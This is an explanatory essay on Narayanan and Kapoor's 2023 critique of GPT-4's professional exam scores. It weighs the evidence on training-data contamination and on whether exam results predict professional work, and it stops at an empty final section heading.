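# Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 critique of GPT-4's professional exam scores

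## What OpenAI reported and what Narayanan and Kapoor objected to

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and write prose. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched it on March 14, 2023, and presented it largely through its scores on exams for people. These included the bar exam that most American lawyers must pass, school biology exams and a sommelier theory test. Six days after the launch, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, subtitled "the wrong answer to the wrong question". They argued that the model's training text might have included the exam questions, and that even if it had not, the scores would be little evidence of how the model would handle a professional's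 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their GPT-4 post on March 20, 2023, according to the *AI evaluation* index page of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The page also lists several later posts on testing, including one from July on whether GPT-4 was getting worse. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they describe AI Snake Oil as a project to call out dubious and harmful uses of AI already in operation. They published a book with the same title in September 2024, and a year later they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology and turned to the medium-term effects of AI. Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to the newsletter's *About us* page. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at the center when the post appeared. He has since finished his degree and will join the University of California, Berkeley,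 as an assistant professor, according to his Princeton biography.

The exam scores mattered so much at the launch partly because OpenAI withheld so much other information about GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training method and the makeup of its training data, citing competition and safety. On the launch page, *GPT-4*, OpenAI explained that it used exams because GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, could seem much alike in casual conversation, and the difference appeared only when a task was complex enough.

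### The exam procedure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other or with people. OpenAI made its exam benchmarks from either the most recent publicly available official past papers or practice exams in study guides it bought for 2022 and 2023.

A prompt is the text, or text and images, that someone gives a model to answer. OpenAI's prompts for multiple-choice papers contained much more than the question. Its printed sample is for the art history exam in the Advanced Placement (AP) series, which American high school students take for college credit. The sample starts with five solved questions, each with a paragraph of reasoning and the correct letter, followed by the question GPT-4 had to answer. GPT-4 then wrote its own paragraph of reasoning and chose a letter.

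For most multiple-choice sections, OpenAI gathered two exam papers. It adjusted its method on one and ran the other, held-out paper once for the final score. This guards against tuning a prompt to suit the held-out paper, but it doesn't help if the training text contained that paper.

For written answers, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a plain instruction and ran each question once. One or two outside contractors with experience grading such essays marked the answers that called for good writing, and OpenAI marked the rest for technical content against the official public guidelines. OpenAI then converted raw marks into exam scores using the best public approximation of each exam's formula. For the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, the formula is 130 plus 40 times the share of correct answers. GPT-4 got 33 of 40 questions right, which gives 130 + 33 = 163. OpenAI looked this score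 up in the latest available distribution of human results, where it falls near the 80th percentile.

OpenAI used a different method for Codeforces, a programming contest website that lists dates and difficulty ratings for its problems. It ran each model on ten recent contests, with ten attempts per problem, then computed the rating at which a contestant with those results would settle. In roughly half of the simulated contests, the model solved no problems.

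Collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, ran the bar exam for OpenAI. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes what they did. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, takes twelve hours over two days. It has 200 multiple-choice questions worth 200 points, six essay questions worth 120, and two performance tests worth 80, in which the candidate drafts a legal document from a supplied file of facts and law.

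For the multiple-choice part, the team used official questions from past exams, which the exam's publisher sells as a full-length practice test. They ran it three times for each combination of prompt and settings and averaged the results. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the average human test-taker. The essays and performance tests came from the July 2022 exam. GPT-4's training data contains little or no material from after its September 2021 cutoff, so it is unlikely to include these questions, though it could easily include an essay question from February 2021.

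Katz and colleagues put no solved examples in the prompt, but they departed from exam conditions in other ways. They gave the model each essay question one subquestion at a time because both GPT-4 and ChatGPT produced more detailed answers that way. Two of the four authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the answers together, using sample answers from the state bars as a guide. They acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official grading. Casetext also had a commercial stake in the result because its new assistant for lawyers, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023).

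None of this casts much doubt on whether GPT-4 passed. It scored 297 points in total (157 for multiple choice, 84 for essays and 56 for the performance tests), and the highest pass mark among the states that use the exam is Arizona's 273. GPT-4 would still have passed in all of those states if the graders had given it 24 fewer points for written work, out of the 140 it received. Its rank among human candidates is less certain, and Martínez disputed it in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023).

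### The scores and the case for using them

OpenAI's full table has 34 rows. The selection below includes some of the weak results, with approximate percentiles among human test-takers in brackets.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 (90th) | 213 (10th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission (120 to 180) | 163 (88th) | 149 (40th) |
| AP Biology (1 to 5) | 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) |
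| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

OpenAI's bar exam figure is one point above the total that Katz and colleagues later published. The results in the table vary much more than one would expect from that figure alone. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 in English literature and slightly worse in the mathematics contest.

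OpenAI also tested where the exam ability came from by comparing the model trained only on the body of text with the finished model, which was also trained on human feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the first averaged 73.7% and the second 74.0%. Whatever produced the scores therefore came largely from training on the text, which is also where copies of exam questions would most likely be. OpenAI searched the text for copies and concluded that they made little difference to the results.

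There is a good case for testing a model this way. Most readers have no feel for the technical measures engineers use to compare language models, but many have sat an exam. Examiners wrote the questions and marking rules without any AI company's product in mind, so OpenAI could choose which exams to report but could not shape the tasks to flatter its model. GPT-4 also did much better than GPT-3.5 on the same exam. On the bar exam's multiple-choice part, accuracy rose from about 49% for ChatGPT to about 76% for GPT-4. That comparison can hold even if an exam doesn't work on a machine as it works on a person, provided that neither model's training text gave it an advantage on the exam. Narayanan and Kapoor regard comparisons between models as meaningless where the training data include the test.

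The strongest evidence for OpenAI's side comes from the bar exam's performance tests. Katz and colleagues expected these to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, because candidates must set aside real law and work only from supplied documents, which are set in an invented jurisdiction. Relying on remembered law can make an answer worse. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 points out of 6, the same as on the essays. This is evidence that it did more than recall, but it comes from two tasks, which the team divided into subquestions and graded itself.

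OpenAI did not present these results as proof that GPT-4 could do a professional's job. The abstract of its report described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" in the same sentence that announced "human-level performance" on exams. Others drew broader conclusions from the scores. The day after the launch, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, described the result as proof that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better. According to Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, the AI ethics specialist Rumman Chowdhury concluded instead that the scores showed a model "incapable of abstract creativity". Both judged the model's general ability from its exam scores, which is the inference Narayanan and Kapoor criticized.

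### The objections

Narayanan and Kapoor objected first that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on material from its training data, which would break the cardinal rule of machine learning. They pointed to GPT-4's record on older and newer Codeforces problems, and they thought OpenAI's search for copied questions was too crude to settle the matter. Their second objection, which they considered deeper, would apply even if every question were new. They argued that a model is trained on so much text that its training data always contains something close to the exam question. It can therefore pass with shallower reasoning than a person needs, so its pass is poor evidence that it has the skills a person who passes would bring to the job. They thought bar exams made this problem worse by emphasizing subject knowledge, a strength of language models, over practical skill. "It's not like a lawyer's job is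 to answer bar exam questions all day," they wrote. They proposed that researchers stop comparing models with professionals, and instead measure how well models carry out real professional tasks and study professionals who use AI tools in their work. They wanted qualitative studies more than quantitative ones at that stage, because the tools were so new that nobody knew the right quantities to measure.

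Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. If the training data included a practice bar question that someone posted on a study forum in 2020 with its answer, a test that used the question would be contaminated. Memorization occurs when a model reproduces material from its training data, whole or in part, instead of working out an answer. If the posted answer was C and an examiner changed the facts so that the correct answer became B, a model that had memorized the post might still answer C. Contamination does not always lead to memorization, because a model may retain nothing usable from a page in its training data. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat memorization as a matter of degree, from exact recall to the reuse of patterns from similar questions. On that view, a new exam avoids exact copies, but the training data still contains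 similar questions, so their concern about training data overlaps with their concern about what exams measure.

They described the latter with a term borrowed from the linguist Emily Bender, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave an example in VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4*. Anyone who runs a biology lab or a barnyard needs to understand that each animal is born, lives for a while and dies, but a biology exam does not ask about this because the examiner can assume that every student knows it. Nobody has checked whether a language model knows it, so the same exam can be a fair test of biology students and a poor one of the model. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), a paper on tests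 for AI systems in business, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's line about the lawyer's job to illustrate benchmarks that "fail to measure what they claim to measure".

The two sides disagreed partly about emphasis and the burden of proof. OpenAI had conceded a gap between exams and the real world, and Narayanan and Kapoor called GPT-4 "genuinely exciting" and expected it to take over some dull, low-stakes work. Narayanan told VentureBeat that people should not read too much into exam results without evidence that they carry over to real tasks, which left open the possibility of such evidence. The post's tagline, that human benchmarks are "meaningless for bots", is stronger than its argument supports, because a bar exam score could be a bad guide to legal work and still reflect a real difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

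In their March post, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed question wording only briefly, treating a model's trouble with a rephrased question as a sign of memorization. In slides for a talk later in 2023, they listed prompt sensitivity as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, alongside construct validity and contamination. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers when the wording, order or format of the request changes.

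## Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

Most of the evidence that GPT-4 had memorized test questions comes from programming. Codeforces dates its problems, so anyone with access to GPT-4 could run a date-split test, comparing the model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff in September 2021.

### The first Codeforces tests

Horace He, a software engineer, posted one such result on Twitter within a week of the launch. GPT-4 solved all ten pre-2021 problems he gave it from the easiest Codeforces category, and none of ten recent problems from the same category.

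Luck is a poor explanation for this result, even though twenty problems is a small sample. GPT-4 solved ten of the twenty. If a problem's date made no difference, every set of ten would have been equally likely. There are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 such sets, and only one contains all ten old problems, so the chance of solving every old problem and no new ones would have been 1 in 184,756.

The calculation does not rule out the possibility that later problems might have been harder or wordier under the same "easy" label. Narayanan and Kapoor's test, described in AI Snake Oil, makes that less plausible. They gave GPT-4 easy problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those from before September 5 and solved none from after September 12. A gradual increase in difficulty would not produce such a sudden drop within one week, let alone in the same month as the cutoff. Narayanan and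 Kapoor did not say how many problems they tried, so their result is weaker evidence than a full study would be.

They also found direct evidence of memorization. When they gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, it answered with a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from its training data. This proves that GPT-4 retained something from pages about Codeforces, but not that it retained the solutions, which are much longer than a web address.

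### Larger tests on the same site

In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the drop on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They had GPT-4 write one program for each problem and submitted it to the site's automatic judge. Codeforces rates each problem by how contestants perform on it, so that a contestant rated 1000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1000.

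| Difficulty rating | Solved, problems up to September 2021 | Solved, later problems |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1100 | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| 1200 to 1600 | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1700 to 2400 | 11.4% | 0% |

Even with five tries at each easy problem, GPT-4 solved 94% of the old problems at least once but only 20% of the new ones. Asking it to explain the algorithm before writing the program raised its success rate on new easy problems only from 11.5% to 16.2%.

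Some of the fall may still have come from newer problems being harder. Since the ratings depend on contestants, a problem rated 800 in 2022 would be harder than one rated 800 in 2012 if contestants had improved in between. There is some sign of this in the figures from Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 solved 73.2% of easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, compared with 81.4% for the whole period before the cutoff. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model whose training data probably ran into 2023, solved 22.7% of easy problems from the twenty months before the cutoff and 12.5% of those from after it.

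The most useful control is GPT-4-turbo, a later version with a training cutoff of April 2023. It did slightly worse than GPT-4 on easy problems from before September 2021 and better on those from between the two models' cutoffs. Both did poorly on problems from after April 2023. If Codeforces problems had simply become much harder in September 2021, GPT-4-turbo's scores should also have dropped sharply then, but they dropped after its own cutoff. The comparison isn't perfect because the models differ, but changes in the problems might explain several points of GPT-4's fall and hardly all seventy.

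In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for a different sign of memorization. If GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should have done better on problems with more copies online. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They tested the launch version of GPT-4 on 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and estimated how the count and the difficulty rating each related to the share of test cases that GPT-4's programs passed.

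They reported the relation as an odds ratio, where 1 means no relation. Before the cutoff, the ratio for GitHub presence was 1.045, so each one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale of mentions went with a 4.5% rise in the odds of passing a test case. That is equivalent to a chance of passing rising from 50% to about 51.1%. After the cutoff, the ratio was 1.000. The effect before the cutoff is small, but GitHub mentions are only a rough measure of how many solutions were in the training data, so the effect's disappearance after the cutoff matters more than its size.

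On problems published after the cutoff, GPT-4 still passed more test cases when the problems were easier, as a human programmer would. This is hard to reconcile with a model that had only stored solutions, which would fail new problems equally at every level. Roberts and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of problems that appeared often on GitHub, which fits the memorization account less well. They could not rule out a hidden factor that affected both a problem's exposure and GPT-4's success on it.

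Roberts and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. People normally write a program to find the number, but the researchers asked GPT-4 for it directly. It got some of the older puzzles right but none of the seventy or so published after the cutoff. A model that doesn't run a program is unlikely to get many of these numbers right unless it has seen the answers.

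### New problems that GPT-4 could solve

Although GPT-4 did poorly on new Codeforces problems, results from other websites show that it could program without a stored answer. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested it on the 50 latest easy problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, more than a year after GPT-4's cutoff. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 52% of the problems. The June version at first appeared to solve only 10%, because it put formatting marks around its code that the site's judge could not run. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, it solved 70%.

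*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported an even higher figure for problems published from September 2023 onward. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 78.4% of the easy ones, 21.2% of the medium ones and 2.3% of the hard ones. In Huang and colleagues' study, the same version had solved about 12% of new easy problems. The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of website. Jain and colleagues took nearly all their problems from LeetCode and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, because they found Codeforces considerably harder.

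GPT-4's low score on new Codeforces problems therefore partly reflects how hard that site's problems are. Memorized solutions had raised its results there far above its real ability, but it was respectable at easier programming tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that new LeetCode problems often resemble old ones, since they regard memorization as a matter of degree. A date-split test cannot settle that point, because it excludes exact copies but not similar problems.

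### OpenAI's search for copies

Before it published the scores, OpenAI checked whether the exam questions appeared in GPT-4's training data. It removed all spaces and symbols from both the questions and the training data. For each question, it then took three random stretches of 50 characters, roughly ten words each, and searched for them in the training data. If any of the three matched, OpenAI flagged the question. It then recalculated each exam score without the flagged questions.

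In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a copy with different names and numbers. This is true only of some questions. If a 1,000-character question differs from a copy online by a single digit in the middle, a random 50-character stretch includes that digit about 5% of the time. The search misses the copy only if all three stretches include the digit, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases. But if a name or number changes at least once in every 50 characters, as could easily happen in a short arithmetic problem, every possible stretch contains a change and the search always misses the copy. It would also miss a thorough paraphrase.

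They suggested measuring the distance between embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a reworded copy's list would be close to the original's. They conceded that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

Their concern about accidental exposure was plausible. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that this happened even though every BIG-bench file contains a marker string meant to help developers exclude it.

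The search could also flag questions that GPT-4 had never seen, a risk OpenAI acknowledged. It looked for the text of the question or its accompanying material and ignored the answer, so a well-known poem in a literature exam could trigger a flag even if the question about it was new. This seems to have happened with the free-response questions in the AP exams. OpenAI took them from 2022, after the cutoff, yet the search flagged four of the five questions in US history and all three in English literature. The search was probably matching quoted sources, unless the small amount of later material in GPT-4's training data included these questions.

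OpenAI defended the scores by comparing GPT-4's results on flagged and unflagged questions. If copied questions had raised its scores, it should have done better on the flagged ones. OpenAI found that the differences were generally small and went in both directions. On the LSAT, where the search flagged 39% of the questions, GPT-4 answered 64.10% of the flagged ones correctly and 83.61% of the rest. In the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did better on the flagged questions, with 75.56% against 60.00%. A self-assessment program for doctors is more informative than either exam because it had the largest sample, 1,080 questions. About 200 of them were flagged, and GPT-4 scored 73.00% on those and 75.11% on the rest.

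The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the flags are. If they are accurate, the LSAT result suggests that exposure to a question's text gave GPT-4 no great advantage. But the copies may have lacked answers, or the flagged questions may have been harder, and with more than thirty exam sections to compare, one gap of that size could be chance. If the flags are unreliable, the unflagged questions may include some that GPT-4 saw in altered form, perhaps with answers. That would leave no clean group for comparison, and the 83.61% could be inflated too. The results are decent evidence that word-for-word copies do not explain the exam scores, but weak evidence about less exact overlap.

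### From programming contests to exams

Narayanan and Kapoor granted in AI Snake Oil that memorized problems did not inflate GPT-4's published Codeforces rating, because OpenAI had used recent contests. But GPT-4 had memorized other contest problems, and OpenAI had taken most of its exams from publicly available material, so the two inferred that OpenAI had probably failed to avoid contamination in the exams too. They could not repeat their test on the exam questions because they knew of no clean way to separate them by date.

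The inference is reasonable as a suspicion, but contests and exams differ in how much of their material becomes public. After a Codeforces contest ends, the site makes every contestant's solutions available, so a model can solve a whole problem by recalling one of those programs. An exam question may circulate without its answer, or not circulate at all.

The AP free-response questions from 2022 are also a partial date-split test. GPT-4 earned 95% of the available marks in US history, 85% in biology, 50% in calculus and 45% in microeconomics, which isn't a general collapse like the one on Codeforces. The evidence is rough, since each exam had only two to seven such questions and OpenAI graded the technical ones itself. Microeconomics is the most suspicious case, because GPT-4 scored 90% on the multiple-choice questions. That gap could be due to memorization, or just to the difference between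 choosing an answer and writing one.

The bar exam attracted the most attention, but it is among the results to which this objection applies least. OpenAI's search flagged none of its questions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote that OpenAI's collaborators seemed to have put together a fresh exam. This was true only of the essays and performance tests, which carried half the points and dated from after the cutoff. GPT-4 earned 140 of the 200 points for that half, and the highest pass mark, Arizona's, is equivalent to 136.5. So if one accepts the team's own grading, GPT-4 was on course to pass even on the questions it was least likely to have seen.

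Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI took another precaution when they tested GPT-4 on the US medical licensing exam in 2023: they used questions from behind a paywall. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, in an update to the AI Snake Oil post, that this made memorization less likely. A paywall is weaker protection than a late date, since subscribers can copy questions onto public pages. It also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that any exam questions in the training data may inflate estimates of a model's usefulness at work.

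### Tests of later models

Researchers have since built date-split testing into programming benchmarks. Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench to collect new contest problems continuously and label them by date, so that a user can score each model only on problems from after its cutoff. In their early results, one DeepSeek model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from that September. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, also did worse on LeetCode problems from after its cutoff. Yet both models' results on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, and several other models, including GPT-4-turbo, showed no sharp drop on either site. If contamination can differ this much between two programming sites, a result from Codeforces is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 had seen the questions on a biology or law exam.

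Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, returned to harder contests, including those on Codeforces, and collected 584 problems before any solutions or discussions appeared online. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70.4% of the easy problems and 25.4% of the medium ones. The easy problems had ratings up to 2000, well above the level at which GPT-4 had failed on new problems two years earlier. o4-mini-high's overall rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants, whereas OpenAI had calculated a rating of 392 for GPT-4. However, OpenAI released o4-mini after Zheng and colleagues had assembled the benchmark, so its result is weaker evidence than a result on problems newer than the model would be.

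Researchers also still test models on old problems. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems and acknowledged that all of them predated the models' cutoffs, so the scores mix recall with reasoning. Even so, GPT-4o solved only 46% when asked for code alone, which shows that a problem's age does not guarantee that a model has memorized a usable solution.

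All these scores come from newer models, so they cannot show that GPT-4 got its 2023 exam results without help from memorized answers. Likewise, GPT-4's failures on new Codeforces problems are not evidence that a 2026 model is reciting answers. Unpublished problems would give clearer evidence about current models, because a model cannot recite an answer that was never in its training data.

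## Do exam scores predict professional work?

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection in AI Snake Oil was that GPT-4 could pass an exam with shallower reasoning than a person needs, so its pass was poor evidence of how well it would do a professional's work. The argument relies on the premise that a person's pass is good evidence because passing takes skills the person will later use at work.

Construct validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test itself, so the same exam could be a fair way to license law graduates and a poor way to assess software. Narayanan and Kapoor expected shallow reasoning to fail on questions where a model has little to draw on, such as the legal consequences of a new technology or court decision. They offered no experiment to support this, and GPT-4's decent marks on the bar exam's performance tests, which use invented law, are some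 evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also treated three claims as one: that the score does not show human-like reasoning, that it does not predict usefulness, and that it does not support ranking GPT-4 against people. One of these can be true while another is false. A pocket calculator does not do sums the way an accountant does, but accountants still find it useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allowed that shallow reasoning may be enough for some tasks. Whether exam scores predict usefulness is an empirical question, and describing how a model reaches its answers cannot settle it. A ranking also depends on who the other candidates were.

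### Bar exams and human lawyers

A reader commented under the post that exams are bad at predicting human performance too, giving the example of a doctor who aces the written test but does poorly in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but answered that the problem is worse for language models because they memorize orders of magnitude more than any person could. Eric Martínez made a similar point in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, writing that GPT-4 can in effect take the bar exam with the books open, which human candidates are not allowed to do.

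Little research has tested whether bar exam scores predict even human lawyers' work. *Putting the Bar to the Test* describes the first study to compare bar scores with ratings of new lawyers' effectiveness. The researchers contacted 1,414 lawyers who had taken Nevada's exam between 2014 and early 2020 and joined the state bar, and 524 took part. Supervisors, peers and judges rated them on 26 skills on a five-point scale. Lawyers whose first exam score was one standard deviation higher were rated 4% higher by judges and 2% higher by supervisors, but no differently by peers. In Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), the law school dean and the bar examiner who worked together on the study called the link between multiple-choice scores and effectiveness "negligible, although positive".

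Those percentages make the link look a little weaker than it is, because the researchers divided each change by five even though no peer gave a rating below 2.5. A 4% change therefore means 0.2 points. The exam score alone explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, a modest correlation of at most about 0.35. Everyone in the study eventually passed, so the result cannot show how people who never passed would have done as lawyers. An analysis of California state bar records, abstracted in *Predictors of Bar Passage*, did link exam scores to later professional discipline, but discipline is a crude measure because very few lawyers ever face it.

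The Nevada result supports one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case and weakens another. If a bar score is a weak guide to how good a lawyer a person will be, it's hard to see why it should be a strong guide to GPT-4's ability at legal work. But the result also suggests that a person's pass was never very good evidence of ability at work, which shrinks the contrast they drew between people and models. Heavy memorization may well make the exam a worse predictor, but it was already a weak one, so it couldn't get much worse.

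### GPT-4's rank among bar candidates

OpenAI put GPT-4's score of 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam at about the 90th percentile without explaining where the percentile came from. The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez found that the figure roughly matches a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which was similar to the uniform one. February is an odd month to choose, because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam.

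Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile for other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The two lower rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 287.6, and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So about 31% of first-timers (62 − 31) passed with a lower score than GPT-4. Since 69% passed, GPT-4 outscored about 45% of those who passed (31/69). Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which corresponds to a score of 300 in the paper's conversion table.

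The 15th percentile for written work is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. It is based on the 140 points that Katz and colleagues awarded, and Martínez doubted those points too. The graders had no official scoring guide, and nobody outside Maryland's bar board knows what marks their sample answers had earned. Official graders, by contrast, train for the job and first practice on a common set of 30 essays until their marks agree. A small scoring error would change the percentile a lot because so many candidates score near the middle. Ten points fewer would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 22nd, and ten points more would move it to the 64th.

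Martínez had another reason to think that a percentile among people makes the model look better than it is. According to Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compared the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile, because a candidate who only needs to pass has little reason to train for a faster time. So OpenAI's "top 10%" was wrong for most purposes, but GPT-4 still passed and far outscored GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers.

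Martínez took GPT-4's weaker essays as a sign that models struggle with the tasks closest to a lawyer's daily work. That seems plausible, but an exam task that resembles legal work may still be a poor predictor of how well someone does that work. In the Nevada study, scores on the performance test, the part of the exam most like practice, explained no more than 3% of the variation in lawyers' ratings. *Caveat Lector (2024)*, a legal study of language models, describes GPT-4's drafting of legal memos as impressive but says a single pass gives little insight into how it would handle real legal problems.

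### People working with models

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated their call for qualitative studies with a figure from Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive. He had reported that 40% of the code submitted by users of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot was AI-generated and unmodified. A lot of code consists of templates that programmers would otherwise copy and paste. If Copilot mostly supplied these templates, the 40% would represent almost no saved effort, and someone would have to watch programmers at work to find out.

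Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz soon ran a randomized trial of legal work with GPT-4, described in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sixty law students did realistic tasks, such as drafting a complaint and a contract, with or without the model, and the researchers graded the work without knowing whether GPT-4 had been used. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, but it cut the time students needed by 12% to 32%, depending on the task. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from a bar exam score. In a later trial, Schwarcz and other colleagues found that newer tools, including OpenAI's o1-preview, improved quality as well. Both trials used students, so they are better evidence about junior lawyers than about experienced ones.

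In an Oxford trial, language models named relevant medical conditions much more often on their own than people did when using them. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Given the same cases directly, three language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion.

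This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about usefulness better than anything in their original post. The models mostly had the knowledge, but much of it got lost in the conversation, which has nothing to do with memorization or shallow reasoning. A doctor would presumably know which details to mention, so the gap might be much smaller for professionals.

### Tests built from professional tasks

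OpenAI has since moved toward the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks drawn from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. Other professionals from the same fields compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*). In the first results, on 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest, with graders judging its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

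The scores rose quickly. In *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026), OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders therefore preferred the human expert's work to GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons.

GDPval avoids the complaint about subject knowledge, since graders judge a finished piece of work. But it still compares a professional with a bot, a framing Narayanan and Kapoor had called misguided. It also leaves out the work of finding out what context a task requires, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they were given more context. An average also doesn't show how bad the losing 15% are. A lawyer who occasionally cited a nonexistent case would soon be in trouble, even if their filings were usually excellent.

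By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting results from a different version of the test, GDPval-AA, in *GPT-5.6* (2026). This version gives models Elo ratings based on how they do against each other, so the ratings can't be converted into win rates against professionals. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. Under the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means that graders would prefer its work about 81% of the time.

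The same page allows a rough check on whether exam-style scores predict professional work across models, which is the best remaining defense of OpenAI's approach in 2023. OpenAI listed seven models' results on both GDPval-AA and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 1,748 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 962 |
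| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 1,494 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.9% | 1,593 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 1,760 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 1,592 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 1,600 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5 on the science questions, but according to the Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's professional work about 99% of the time. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.2, which is effectively no relationship with so few models.

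Exam scores may still have been informative in some cases. All seven models scored within three points of each other on GPQA, so there was hardly any difference for the test to measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much further apart on the bar exam, and that gap probably reflected some difference in ability at work. But newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a rising exam score is decent evidence of general progress and weak evidence about any particular profession.

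### Open-ended work and the prospect of replacement

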